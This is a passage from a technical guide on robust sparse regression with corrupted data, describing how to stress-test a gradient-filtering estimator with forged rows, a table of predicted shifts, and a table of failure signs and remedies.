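5. In every round, track λ* relative to the threshold, the number of deletions, the share of them that were forged, and the error ‖β − β*‖. Compare the final error with that of the lasso and of a fit to the clean rows only.
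6. Multiply all the coefficients by ten and run the test again. The final error should not change.

The planted direction should lie on the true inputs, because hard thresholding removes small errors elsewhere. In the running example, the forged rows can have +1 on five of the true inputs, −1 on the other five, and normal draws elsewhere. At β*, the prediction for such a row is zero, so a response of −r leaves a residual of r. Reversing all the signs in half of the rows keeps the averages at zero. Each forged gradient then has a component of 3.16r along the planted direction.

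The table shows what one gradient estimate at β* should look like with plenty of data, 5% forged rows and a threshold of 4.5. The last column does not account for the clean rows that the filter deletes by mistake.

| Residual r | λ* before filtering | Shift without the filter | Shift after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2.7 | 4.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
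| 4 | 8.6 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The most harmful attack stays just below the threshold, because the filter deletes most of the forged rows in a stronger one. A test with only extreme outliers would therefore make the filter look better than it is, so the analyst should vary r and report the worst case. After the full loop, the error from the first three attacks is only about two thirds of the shift in the table, because the estimate moves towards the forged rows and reduces their residuals. An adversary can compensate by starting with a larger r, so the sweep should continue beyond 2.7.

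Two other attacks are worth including. The decoy rows from the earlier sections test whether the estimator selects the right inputs. Deleting the clean rows with the most extreme gradients along one direction tests how the estimator copes with losing good data, which no filter can restore. When Anderson and Phillips deleted extreme points this way, no method did better than the plain average.

### Signs of failure

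| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| threshold too low | The filter deletes many rows even from simulated clean data, or deletes more than 1.5εn rows while λ* stays above the threshold. | Recompute the scale and set the threshold by simulation. |
| too few rows | On clean data, λ* is already close to the threshold. Two random halves of the table give different inputs. | Use trimming, or a smaller sparsity limit. |
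| κ too large | The error falls very slowly or stalls, and the selected inputs keep changing from round to round. | Keep more coordinates, or drop nearly duplicate inputs. |
| ε too large | The final error grows when the coefficients are multiplied by ten. Estimates for neighbouring values on the ε grid disagree. | Find more trustworthy rows, since tuning cannot fix this. |

A long running time can also be a sign of too few rows. Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed that the version of the filter that does not use sparsity had a large error on small samples and also took longer to stop.

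Trimming degrades quickly as κ grows. Its error bound is proportional to κ², the largest ε it tolerates is proportional to 1/κ², and the number of rows it needs is proportional to κ⁴. In the running example, raising κ from 1 to 2 increases the error from 0.16 to 0.63 and lowers the tolerable corruption from about 2% to 0.5%. Regression without sparsity has a similar problem. Adil and colleagues cite a method that runs in nearly linear time when κ is small, but its error is of order σ√ε κ, or 2.2 at κ = 10.

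The multiplication test works because the length of β* affects the final error only when the gradient estimates are too inaccurate for the loop to converge.

On the real table, β* is unknown, so the analyst cannot plot the error curve. The analyst can still follow λ*, the deletions and the selected inputs, and can compare the median absolute residual on held-out rows. This comparison is a weak check because an error of 0.5σ raises the typical residual by only 12%, and forging 5% of the held-out rows can shift the median by about as much.
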